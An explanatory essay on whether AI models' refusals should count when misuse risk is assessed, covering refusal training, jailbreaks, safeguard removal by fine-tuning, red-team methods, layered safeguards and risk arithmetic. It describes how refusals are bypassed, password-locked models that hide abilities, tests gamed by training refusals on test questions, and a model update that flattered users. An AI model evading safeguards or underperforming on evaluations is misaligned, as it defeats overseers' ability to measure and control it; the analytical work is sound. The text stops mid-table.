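# Whether an AI model's refusals should count when its misuse risk is assessed

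## What refusal is and where it enters an assessment of misuse risk

An AI model refuses when, because of its training, it withholds help that it could give. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents learn things from their training data that would help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so developers train them to refuse such requests. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around this training, and anyone with a copy of the model can undo it. Assessors, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside research group, must therefore decide how much weight to give refusals when they estimate the harm people might do with a model. Some would leave refusals out of the estimate. Others would count them as one layer of protection among several, to the extent that tests show they work. Some people also doubt that anyone can judge misuse risk from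 a model's answers at all, refusals included.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, which does little to make it refuse requests. Refusal comes mostly from post-training, when a developer shapes the model into an assistant, typically by training it first on worked examples and then with rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. To make the worked examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt on a sensitive subject, along with the company's written policy on that subject, and has it answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the reward step, known as reinforcement learning, the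 model writes its own answers, other models score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

OpenAI used to train its reasoning models by rewarding them for correctly complying or correctly refusing, so much depended on a guess about the user's intent. That guess is unreliable for dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. Yuan and colleagues gave the model o3 two requests for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and one worded more suspiciously. It answered the first in full and refused the second outright.

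OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward r = h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. To use invented numbers, a complete answer to a dangerous question might get 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but not very helpful, so it might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. An answer that withholds the dangerous specifics, explains the general principle and points to a legitimate source of help might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so training moves the model towards answers like that. OpenAI calls them safe-completions. They make misuse risk a little harder to assess, because a model trained this way often gives a partial answer, and the assessor has to decide whether that counts as a refusal.

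Developers also try to make refusals more robust through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls this effective but notes that developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three common training methods on three models with eight or nine billion parameters and found that the choice of method changes how the model computes a refusal internally. No method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving refusal easy to correct. These models are small, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

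### Refusing and being unable

A person who gets no useful answer from a model cannot easily tell whether it was unwilling or unable to help. The wording of the reply offers some evidence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, found that 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited inability. But training shapes the reasons a model gives, so they are weak evidence of what it knows.

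A better test is how easily someone could remove the failure. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, based its guidelines for evaluators on that idea. The guidelines class an ethical refusal as a "spurious" failure, along with a model's mistaken claim that it cannot, for instance, use the internet, because a small amount of further training would probably remove either one. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept and a lack of expertise in the field are "real" failures. METR tells evaluators to fix spurious failures and rerun the test, or to count the run as a success. Real failures count as failures if they persist after an honest effort to improve the model. METR offered the guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them.

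Correcting for refusals can change the conclusion drawn from a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model that the company released in September 2026, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge in biology. Astra scored 63.33%, compared with 80% for experts, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. That adjustment is generous, since the model would surely have got some of them wrong. But if it had done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the experts. On two other biology tests, the same adjustment added between four and eight points, but Astra remained above the threshold on one and below it on the other.

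OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound on performance in the test. It also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could improve performance. These statements are compatible because counting refusals as successes removes only one reason for underestimating a model.

### Protection in the weights and protection around them

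A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Protections that a developer trains into the weights are called model-level safeguards, and refusal is the main one. System-level safeguards are protections that the developer operates outside the model. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls both kinds "misuse safeguards", a term that covers any technical measure that keeps users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system.

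*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a full set of safeguards. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers (separate models that screen each request and each answer), identity checks, account bans, reports to the police in the worst cases, cash bounties for people who disclose a way past the safeguards, and daily retraining against whatever those people find. An outsider whose harmful request is blocked may not know which safeguard blocked it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses "refusal" for any uninformative reply, including one that a classifier triggers. The debate over refusal is mostly about a narrower sense of the word, the behaviour trained into the model's weights.

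Tests can measure refusal separately from the other layers of protection. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to hostile prompts without the classifiers that protect it in normal service. In normal service, Astra can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when OpenAI's systems flag a user as potentially high-risk. Developers can loosen protection for particular customers through vetted access, which means giving a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocked Astra's advanced hacking functions at launch and planned to open them later to trusted users in a programme called Daybreak.

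All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights. Such a model is called hosted or closed-weight, and users can reach it only through the developer's service. By contrast, anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose code and training data are also public. Some developers offer one of the middle levels, which lets customers train a hosted model further for their own purposes. This gives customers a limited ability to change the weights without receiving a copy of them.

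When someone downloads an open-weight model, they get its model-level safeguards but not the developer's classifiers, identity checks or account bans. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have much the same effect, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Refusal can fail in three ways. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who can train the model further may train the refusals out of it. Someone who has the weights may edit them directly, with the same result. The last two methods both change the weights, and are called safeguard removal. To estimate the worst case, researchers sometimes use further training both to remove refusals and to increase dangerous skills. This is called adversarial fine-tuning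 or, by OpenAI, malicious fine-tuning.

### What the assessor wants to know

An assessor may ask two questions about misuse risk. The first, the capability question, is what the model could do for a determined misuser. Assessors usually answer it by testing a helpful-only variant, which the developer has trained or altered not to refuse. The result determines whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protection. The second question is how much risk remains in the released model after its safeguards are taken into account, which is called residual risk. Assessors answer it by attacking the model with its safeguards on. The safety gap is the difference between the harmful help a model gives as released and the harmful help it can give with its safeguards removed.

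Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that it is misleading to assess only whether a model refuses dangerous requests or only whether it has dangerous abilities. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe until someone finds a way past the refusals. If a model complies but has no dangerous abilities, its compliance may do little harm, and its weak refusals matter mainly because more capable successors may share them. They think a model that has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably may be fit for release as a hosted service with suitable restrictions, but is clearly unfit for release with open weights. They add that tests of the safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm, since no tester can find every jailbreak.

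Refusals interfere with measuring a model's capability. METR, OpenAI and Bowen and colleagues all want them removed or corrected for, because an assessor can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. When the assessor is estimating residual risk, however, a refusal that holds up under attack might reasonably lower the estimate. Much of the dispute is about which of these questions refusals may help answer. People who dismiss refusals are often thinking of what a model could do, while those who give them weight are often thinking of a service as its customers use it. The two questions are harder to separate for open-weight models, because anyone can alter the released model.

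An assessment can also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. A model with alarming abilities may add little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when developers apply this reasoning repeatedly, each release may add an acceptable amount of risk, but these amounts accumulate.

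### The arithmetic of expected harm

A simple formula shows where refusal enters:

expected added harm = number of misusers × chance of getting help past the safeguards × uplift × size of harm

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gives internet search as an example of an existing tool to compare against. A model that helps with one step may not help with the whole task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to completing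 the multistage laboratory work.

Capability tests provide evidence about uplift, while refusal affects the chance that a user gets help. Treating that chance as a single percentage is misleading, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose 200 people try to misuse a model. The model's help would raise the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points for each of the 190 who are unskilled and by 5 points for each of the ten who are skilled. Suppose also that every success does the same amount of harm. If the model never refuses, it adds 190 × 0.005 = 0.95 expected successes among the unskilled and 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 among the skilled, or 1.45 in all. Now suppose refusals stop 190 of the 200 people, or 95%, from getting help. If those 190 are a random selection, 5% of the added harm remains on average. If they are the 190 unskilled people, the 0.50 expected successes among the skilled remain, which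 is about 34% of the added harm.

| Effect of refusal | Added successes, unskilled | Added successes, skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nobody | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Stops 95% at random | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Stops only the unskilled, also 95% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If refusal stops 95% of misusers, it cuts the expected harm by 95% when those who get through are as dangerous on average as those it stops, but by only about 66% when the skilled get through. The remaining risk is about seven times as high in the second case. A developer who reports only the 95% figure hasn't shown which case applies.

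The gap depends on the assumption that the people who get past refusal are also the ones who gain most from the model. If all 200 gained 0.5 points, stopping the unskilled would leave 0.05 expected successes, the same as stopping 95% at random. The assumption about who gets past is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users of open-weight models to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and raises concern about highly motivated users. It is less clear who gains most. CSIS points out that the danger a model adds depends on who uses it, because a beginner, a specialist, a well-funded group and a government start with different resources and lack different things. An expert may gain a lot because only one step is missing, or may need no help at all.

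Clymer and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula, which treats safeguards as a delay. They write the risk as R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time that people are willing to put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who puts in time t. They calculate R with the safeguarded model available and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards shift p(t). If someone would need 100 hours with an unrestricted model to reach a given chance of success, they need 100 hours plus the time it takes to evade the safeguards. Some people give up before then. To estimate the delay, the developer pays skilled testers to attack the safeguards and records how many harmful requests they get through, and how quickly. On this view, a refusal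 that can be bypassed in ten minutes does very little to stop someone who is prepared to work for months, even if it turns away most casual users. Clymer and colleagues call the formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Misusers can also get past refusals with a method someone else found. If one of the ten skilled people in the example publishes a jailbreak that works on every request and takes no skill to use, the other 190 can misuse the model again and the figure returns to 1.45. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind in a hosted model. With their example settings, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, which left enough time for the developer to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Their argument covers only hosted assistants, and both remedies require the developer to control the copy of the model people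 are using.

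## The case for leaving refusal out of the count

People who would leave refusals out of a misuse estimate usually argue that a model's abilities last longer than its refusals. Training puts the abilities into the weights, and every copy has them. Whether a copy refuses a harmful request depends on who holds it, what they have tried, and what the developer has fixed recently. An assessor who wants an estimate that will still hold next year therefore has a reason to look only at ability. METR, UK AISI and several groups of researchers have argued for parts of this view, though few of them would ignore refusals in every setting.

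### A refusal can hide an ability

METR's guidelines tell evaluators to correct for refusals because a test should measure what people could get out of a model with a plausible amount of extra work. After the test, an employee might modify the model, or outsiders might do so if the weights are published or stolen. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying different prompts, and no evaluator can set a firm upper limit on what clever prompting will achieve. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

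To check whether a test has this weakness, METR suggested training a "password-locked" model, which performs below its real level unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator then runs the whole procedure on the locked model without the password. A good procedure should recover the hidden ability and give the same score as it would for the unlocked model. If the score is lower, the test was partly measuring willingness. METR considered this check ideal but did not require it.

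With some published results, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the skill or that it declined to use it. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards on, and had reported, without giving a rate, that the model refused more often than earlier ones. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. OpenAI's adjusted score for GPT-6 Astra avoided this problem.

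This is a good argument for correcting capability tests, but a refusal that makes a model look less capable than it is can still stop someone from getting help.

### Abilities outlast safeguards

A stronger reason for discounting refusals is that they may stop working after the assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of somebody publishing a working jailbreak for a model is 3% in any week. The chance of getting through a year without one is 0.97^52, or about 21%. If the developer hosts the model and needs two weeks to repair each failure, the model is exposed for only about 6% of the time, but a patient misuser can wait for one of those periods. If the weights are public, the developer can repair the next version but not the copies people already have, so those copies remain exposed permanently after the first failure.

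Nobody knows the real weekly figure for any model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, describes safeguards as "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that there are few ways to judge whether they are adequate in real conditions. An assessor who counts refusals is relying on a quantity that is hard to measure and likely to change.

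Theft could also make refusals irrelevant. Bowen and colleagues point out that companies often keep a version of the model from before its safety training, or make one for testing, and a thief or a disloyal employee might take that version, which would have no refusals to remove. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, judged that the security of frontier AI companies was far from robust. They also gave a reason to worry less about the most sophisticated attackers. As long as AI does not greatly exceed human ability, a state with its own experts may find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to invest heavily in getting help from a model. This weakens the argument from theft, because the people best able to steal a model may be among those who need it least. But that may change as models improve, and a stolen copy could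 also spread to people who do need it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can retrain the model without having to steal them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, and that tamper-resistant training can at most make this burdensome. People have already made thousands of modified open-weight text models, trained specifically to disable safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with every one.

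Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. At most, it could have slowed the model's spread by taking down the official copy.

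UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports tests from 2026, also describes refusal training in open-weight models as "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights. Safeguards barely impeded the institute's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two open-weight models whose results it published, occasionally refused a task, but the testers still completed their work.

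Giving refusals too much credit can therefore be worse than giving them too little. If an assessor gives too little credit to a hosted model's refusals, the developer loses some revenue and inconveniences some customers, but it can relax its restrictions a few months later. If an assessor gives too much credit to an open-weight model's refusals, nobody can correct the decision. Some people would accept that risk because they value open models highly, and UK AISI itself lists many benefits of releasing weights. Those benefits are a reason to tolerate more misuse risk, but they do not make the refusals more durable.

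### Refusing the test questions

A developer can also train a model to refuse the kinds of questions that appear in tests. The model then scores lower on a test of dangerous help, but a person who asks in some other way gets as much help as before. This can happen unintentionally if the developer trains and tests the model on requests that are too similar.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices on the blog AI Lab Watch, discussed the safeguards at Elon Musk's company xAI in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). xAI had adopted a rule that a model with dangerous abilities must answer fewer than one in twenty "restricted queries". It reported that its model Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even when testers used jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the model's rate was 14%. About a week after xAI claimed to have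 safeguards in place, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for help making a nerve agent, though it stopped doing so soon afterwards.

Stein-Perlman guessed that the mismatch might arise because xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated the user's bad intentions outright. Whatever the cause, the figure depended heavily on which questions xAI asked. A low average can also hide a single jailbreak that works on every request. Stein-Perlman concluded that meeting xAI's threshold provided "little evidence of safety".

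Developers find it harder to lower a model's score through refusals when the evaluator removes the refusals first. The score then falls if the model has lost the ability being tested, or if the evaluator hasn't tried hard enough to bring it out. A developer that wants a low score can still exploit weak testing, which is why METR's guidelines require a written explanation of every failed run and suggest that another team try to do better.

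The Grok 4 case is evidence against counting refusal rates measured on a fixed list of questions. It is much weaker evidence against counting refusals that have held up when skilled people tried to defeat them. Stein-Perlman wanted xAI to run that kind of test. He thinks the robustness of a model's safeguards is what matters once the model has dangerous abilities.

### The strict and moderate versions

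On the strict version of the view, refusals never lower an estimate of misuse risk. On the moderate version, they don't count when an assessor decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but they may count later, when the developer decides how to release it.

| | Has the model reached a capability threshold? | Is it safe to offer as a hosted service? | Is it safe to release the weights? |
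|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ignore refusals | Ignore refusals | Ignore refusals |
| Moderate | Ignore refusals | Count them if they hold up under attack | Give them little or no credit |

The two versions nearly agree about open-weight models. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls testing what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" before releasing its weights. Bowen and colleagues, who take the moderate position, argue that even strong refusals would not justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

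The strict version, which gives refusals no credit, is much harder to defend for hosted models, and the main arguments for discounting refusals don't require it. It would make sense if theft of the model or a lasting jailbreak were close to certain. Otherwise, the chance that refusals will fail is a reason to give them less credit, and an assessor would need a further reason to give them none.

NIST follows the moderate version in its draft guidelines. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether the model is, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model meets the definition even if it comes with safeguards meant to keep users from using those abilities. Later in the process, NIST asks the developer to assess the "residual risk" with the safeguards in place and use the result to decide how to release the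 model.

NIST attaches conditions to that credit. Before relying on a safeguard, the developer should have evidence that it works, for instance from a team that has tried to break it with resources comparable to a real attacker's. The developer should also consider leaving a margin of safety, because people will keep finding ways around the safeguards after release. The margin should be wider where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain. If the plan includes keeping the weights secret, the developer should sufficiently reduce the risk of theft before building the model.

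Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit on the remaining risk would, in principle, be better than a capability threshold. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, since abilities are easier to measure.

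Suppose a threshold is set at 60 points on some test of dangerous ability, and a model scores 75 with its refusals removed and 20 with them in place. If the refusals count, the model is below the threshold, and the developer can rely on them alone, without adding classifiers, monitoring users or tightening its security. If they don't count, the model is over the threshold and the developer has to add other protections, though refusals can still be part of the overall system. This seems to be the best argument for the moderate version, and it holds even if the refusals are quite good.

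### Whether developers would still build safeguards

The main objection to ignoring refusals is that it overstates the risk of a well-guarded hosted model. In the earlier example of 200 would-be misusers, an estimate that ignored refusals would be about twenty times too high if refusals stopped 95% of people at random, and nearly three times too high even if every skilled misuser got through.

The strict version can miss large differences between real models. Bowen and colleagues tested two hosted OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, on questions about dangerous chemistry. Both got 70% to 75% correct on a multiple-choice test, so a strict assessor would put them in the same class. But when the researchers asked 39 openly dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10% to 15%. Bowen and colleagues thought that, if the test scores were unacceptably high, o1 might still be fit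 for a hosted service with good security, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. The sample was small and the researchers made no serious effort to break the refusals, so it is unclear how much of o1's advantage would survive a determined attack. It would probably still matter for casual users.

If an assessment gives no credit for refusals, a developer can't get a better result by improving them. The reasons for ignoring refusals may also apply to other safeguards, because a thief who takes the weights also escapes the developer's classifiers and account bans, and those can fail after release too. To be consistent, an assessor who ignores refusals should then ignore the other safeguards as well. A carefully guarded hosted service would look as risky as publishing the weights, and the developer would have less reason to choose the service.

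Stein-Perlman's view of hosted models partly supports this objection, though he strongly criticizes xAI's safeguards. He considers misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem, partly because a hosted model adds danger only where it is more useful than the open-weight, poorly guarded and stolen models that misusers could use instead. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so a hosted model's refusals matter most for its newest abilities. He also thinks companies could stop offering their models widely if misuse became serious.

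Defenders of the moderate version can reply that the threshold provides the incentive. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, abilities at that level would "require new mitigations". Google DeepMind similarly says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that once a model reaches a threshold, the company can no longer justify releasing it on the grounds that the model is unable to do serious harm, and must add safeguards. So a developer that wants to release a dangerous model has to build safeguards, and better refusals can help it show that they are good enough.

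Those who would leave refusals out can also argue that giving credit for them too early creates a bad incentive. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Refusals would be a convenient way to do this, because training a model to decline familiar questions takes less work than making it safe against people who keep trying.

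Leaving refusals out also rewards developers for protections that survive changes to the weights, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In a joint study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. A filtered model gets a lower score even with its refusals removed, so its developer gets credit under the strict version as well. However, Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked best when developers remove whole scientific domains, and that it is unclear whether it can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending computer networks.

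These replies defend the moderate version well. They do less for the strict one, which can reward filtering but gives the developer of a hosted model no reason to improve its refusals. But the moderate version depends on somebody enforcing the threshold. The companies wrote the policies that METR compared, and a company that writes its own threshold can set it high or revise it when a model gets close. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Until regulators do, the pressure a threshold puts on a developer to build safeguards will depend largely on how seriously that developer takes its own policy.

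## The case for counting refusal as one tested layer among several

Under the moderate version, refusals can count when a developer decides how to release a model, provided they hold up under attack. People who see refusal as one layer among several would use testing to decide how much refusals should count. The longer a model's refusals hold out against skilled testers, the more they count. The developer tests them together with the classifiers, monitoring, account bans and repairs that surround the model in a hosted service. The tests have to show that the whole set of protections keeps the remaining risk acceptably low and that this risk would be higher without the refusals, but not that refusals are reliable on their own.

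### From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer can make this argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do serious harm. Refusals don't support this kind of case because they don't reduce the model's abilities. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and argues that its protections keep people from misusing them.

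The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for assembling the evidence. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, and against whom. It then lists the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders running the tests or checking the results. It plans how to repeat the assessment, because new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough and writes down its reasons, ideally for outsiders to criticise.

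These steps don't establish how strong a developer's safeguards have to be. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, try to work this out by turning test results into a number. Their hypothetical developer worries about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who might spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat write requests that such a person would need answered. The paid testers, known as a red team, then try to get the answers from the protected model while the developer times them. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only variant gives.

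The result depends heavily on who the testers are and what they may do. Clymer and colleagues want testers who have a record of evading safeguards, earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company. The testers may reword the requests, attack the easiest ones first and use anything a real misuser could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds the time they would need to get a new one, because real bans would disrupt the test. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

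The developer then works out how many misusers the delay would discourage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt some attack and that each needs 60 useful answers. With a helpful-only variant, each could use three answers a day, so the work would take 20 days. The red team spent 40 days evading the safeguards to get 60 answers, and adding that delay brings the total to 60 days with the released model. With no model, the work would take 120 days. Experts estimate how many people would persist for each length of time, and give anyone who finishes a one in 1,000 chance of success.

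| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 2 | 0.002 | – |
| Helpful-only variant | 20 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Released model with safeguards | 60 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The safeguards remove about 83% of the risk the model would otherwise add, even though they stop nobody who is willing to work for 60 days. Multiplying the last column by the damage from one success gives the added risk in lives or money. If the developer had set its limit at 0.01 added successes a year, it could release the model. But if the safeguards add only ten days to a misuser's work, and 35 people would persist for the 30 days then needed, the model would add 0.033 successes a year, more than three times the limit.

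After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this. They call the figure arbitrary, but it is shorter than the three months the developer had after a sudden failure in their simulation.

The formula relies on uncertain inputs. It also rests on the assumptions that the model affects risk only by saving time, and that misusers would make the same requests in the same order no matter how difficult the safeguards made this. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose values that err towards overstating the risk. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method works best for slow misuse projects that need a lot of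 help from the model. It is hard to apply where a few answers could do serious harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave very fast threats as an open problem.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several routes. A developer might also argue that society can withstand the misuse, for instance because operators have made critical infrastructure harder to attack. In the formula, that would lower the chance of success or the damage from each success, even if the model's refusals stayed the same.

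The method doesn't score refusals separately, because the testers attack refusals and classifiers at the same time. To measure what refusals contribute, the developer could repeat the test with a helpful-only variant of the model behind the same classifiers. If the delay fell from 40 days to 35, refusals would account for five days. This would be the most direct way to credit refusals in proportion to their measured strength, but the developer would have to pay for a second round of red-teaming.

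### The protections around Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an argument of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, it graded its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). At the baseline, ASL-2, it trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It required the stricter ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

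Anthropic kept the refusal training and built other protections around it. Classifiers screened requests and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons. Slower but more accurate monitors checked for jailbreaks afterwards. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a serious jailbreak, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and prepared to retrain the classifiers quickly.

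Anthropic didn't think refusal was enough on its own. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that widely known universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most AI models of the time. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so a misuser who has one can keep getting help. Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on these jailbreaks and worried less about someone extracting a single fact.

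It had tested an earlier set of classifiers in a public challenge, with eight questions related to chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Answers from successful jailbreaks were also less complete, averaging 4.8 points for useful detail over the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a helpful-only model. That gap may overstate the loss of detail, because people moved on to the next question as soon as they reached the passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

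Anthropic also tested how well it could repair the classifiers. It trained a new classifier on variations of the older half of about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, and the success rate of the attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took less than an hour and evaluation another one or two hours, but deploying the new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked on some advanced biology tests from 17.9% to 21.5%.

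These are good results, but the system tested was not exactly the one Anthropic released. The company deployed smaller classifiers than the ones in the challenge and had tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests. It acknowledged that they might be easier to defeat.

Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Clymer and colleagues would have turned this into an estimate of harm, but Anthropic thought nobody could quantify the risk with confidence. It instead asked whether it had put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. That standard is easier to meet because the developer never has to state how much risk remains. An estimate based on guesses might inspire too much confidence, but it would let outsiders see which guesses the decision depends on.

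Under the original policy behind these levels, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, it rewrote the policy around published safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has in service (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has its notes on the levels in an appendix.

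In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as these for models with similar abilities, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. In one of its Risk Reports, Anthropic again assessed the threat from publicly known universal jailbreaks and listed the same main layers of protection. It went further with its newer model Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated misusers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

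### How much three layers stop

Suppose a service has three layers (refusal, a classifier and a monitor) and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If a single trick causes every miss and works on all three layers, 10% get through, which is no better than having one layer.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can greatly increase the share of attempts that get past all of them. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attempts, and 1% of attempts use a trick that defeats all three. Each layer then misses about 9.1% of the other attempts. If the layers fail independently on those, the share of all attempts that gets past all three is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.1%. That is roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected if the layers were fully independent. Making each layer better at stopping ordinary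 attempts would barely help, because nearly all of the 1.1% comes from the shared trick.

The same overlap determines how much credit refusal deserves:

| How the layers fail | Gets past classifier and monitor | Gets past refusal as well | Reduction due to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
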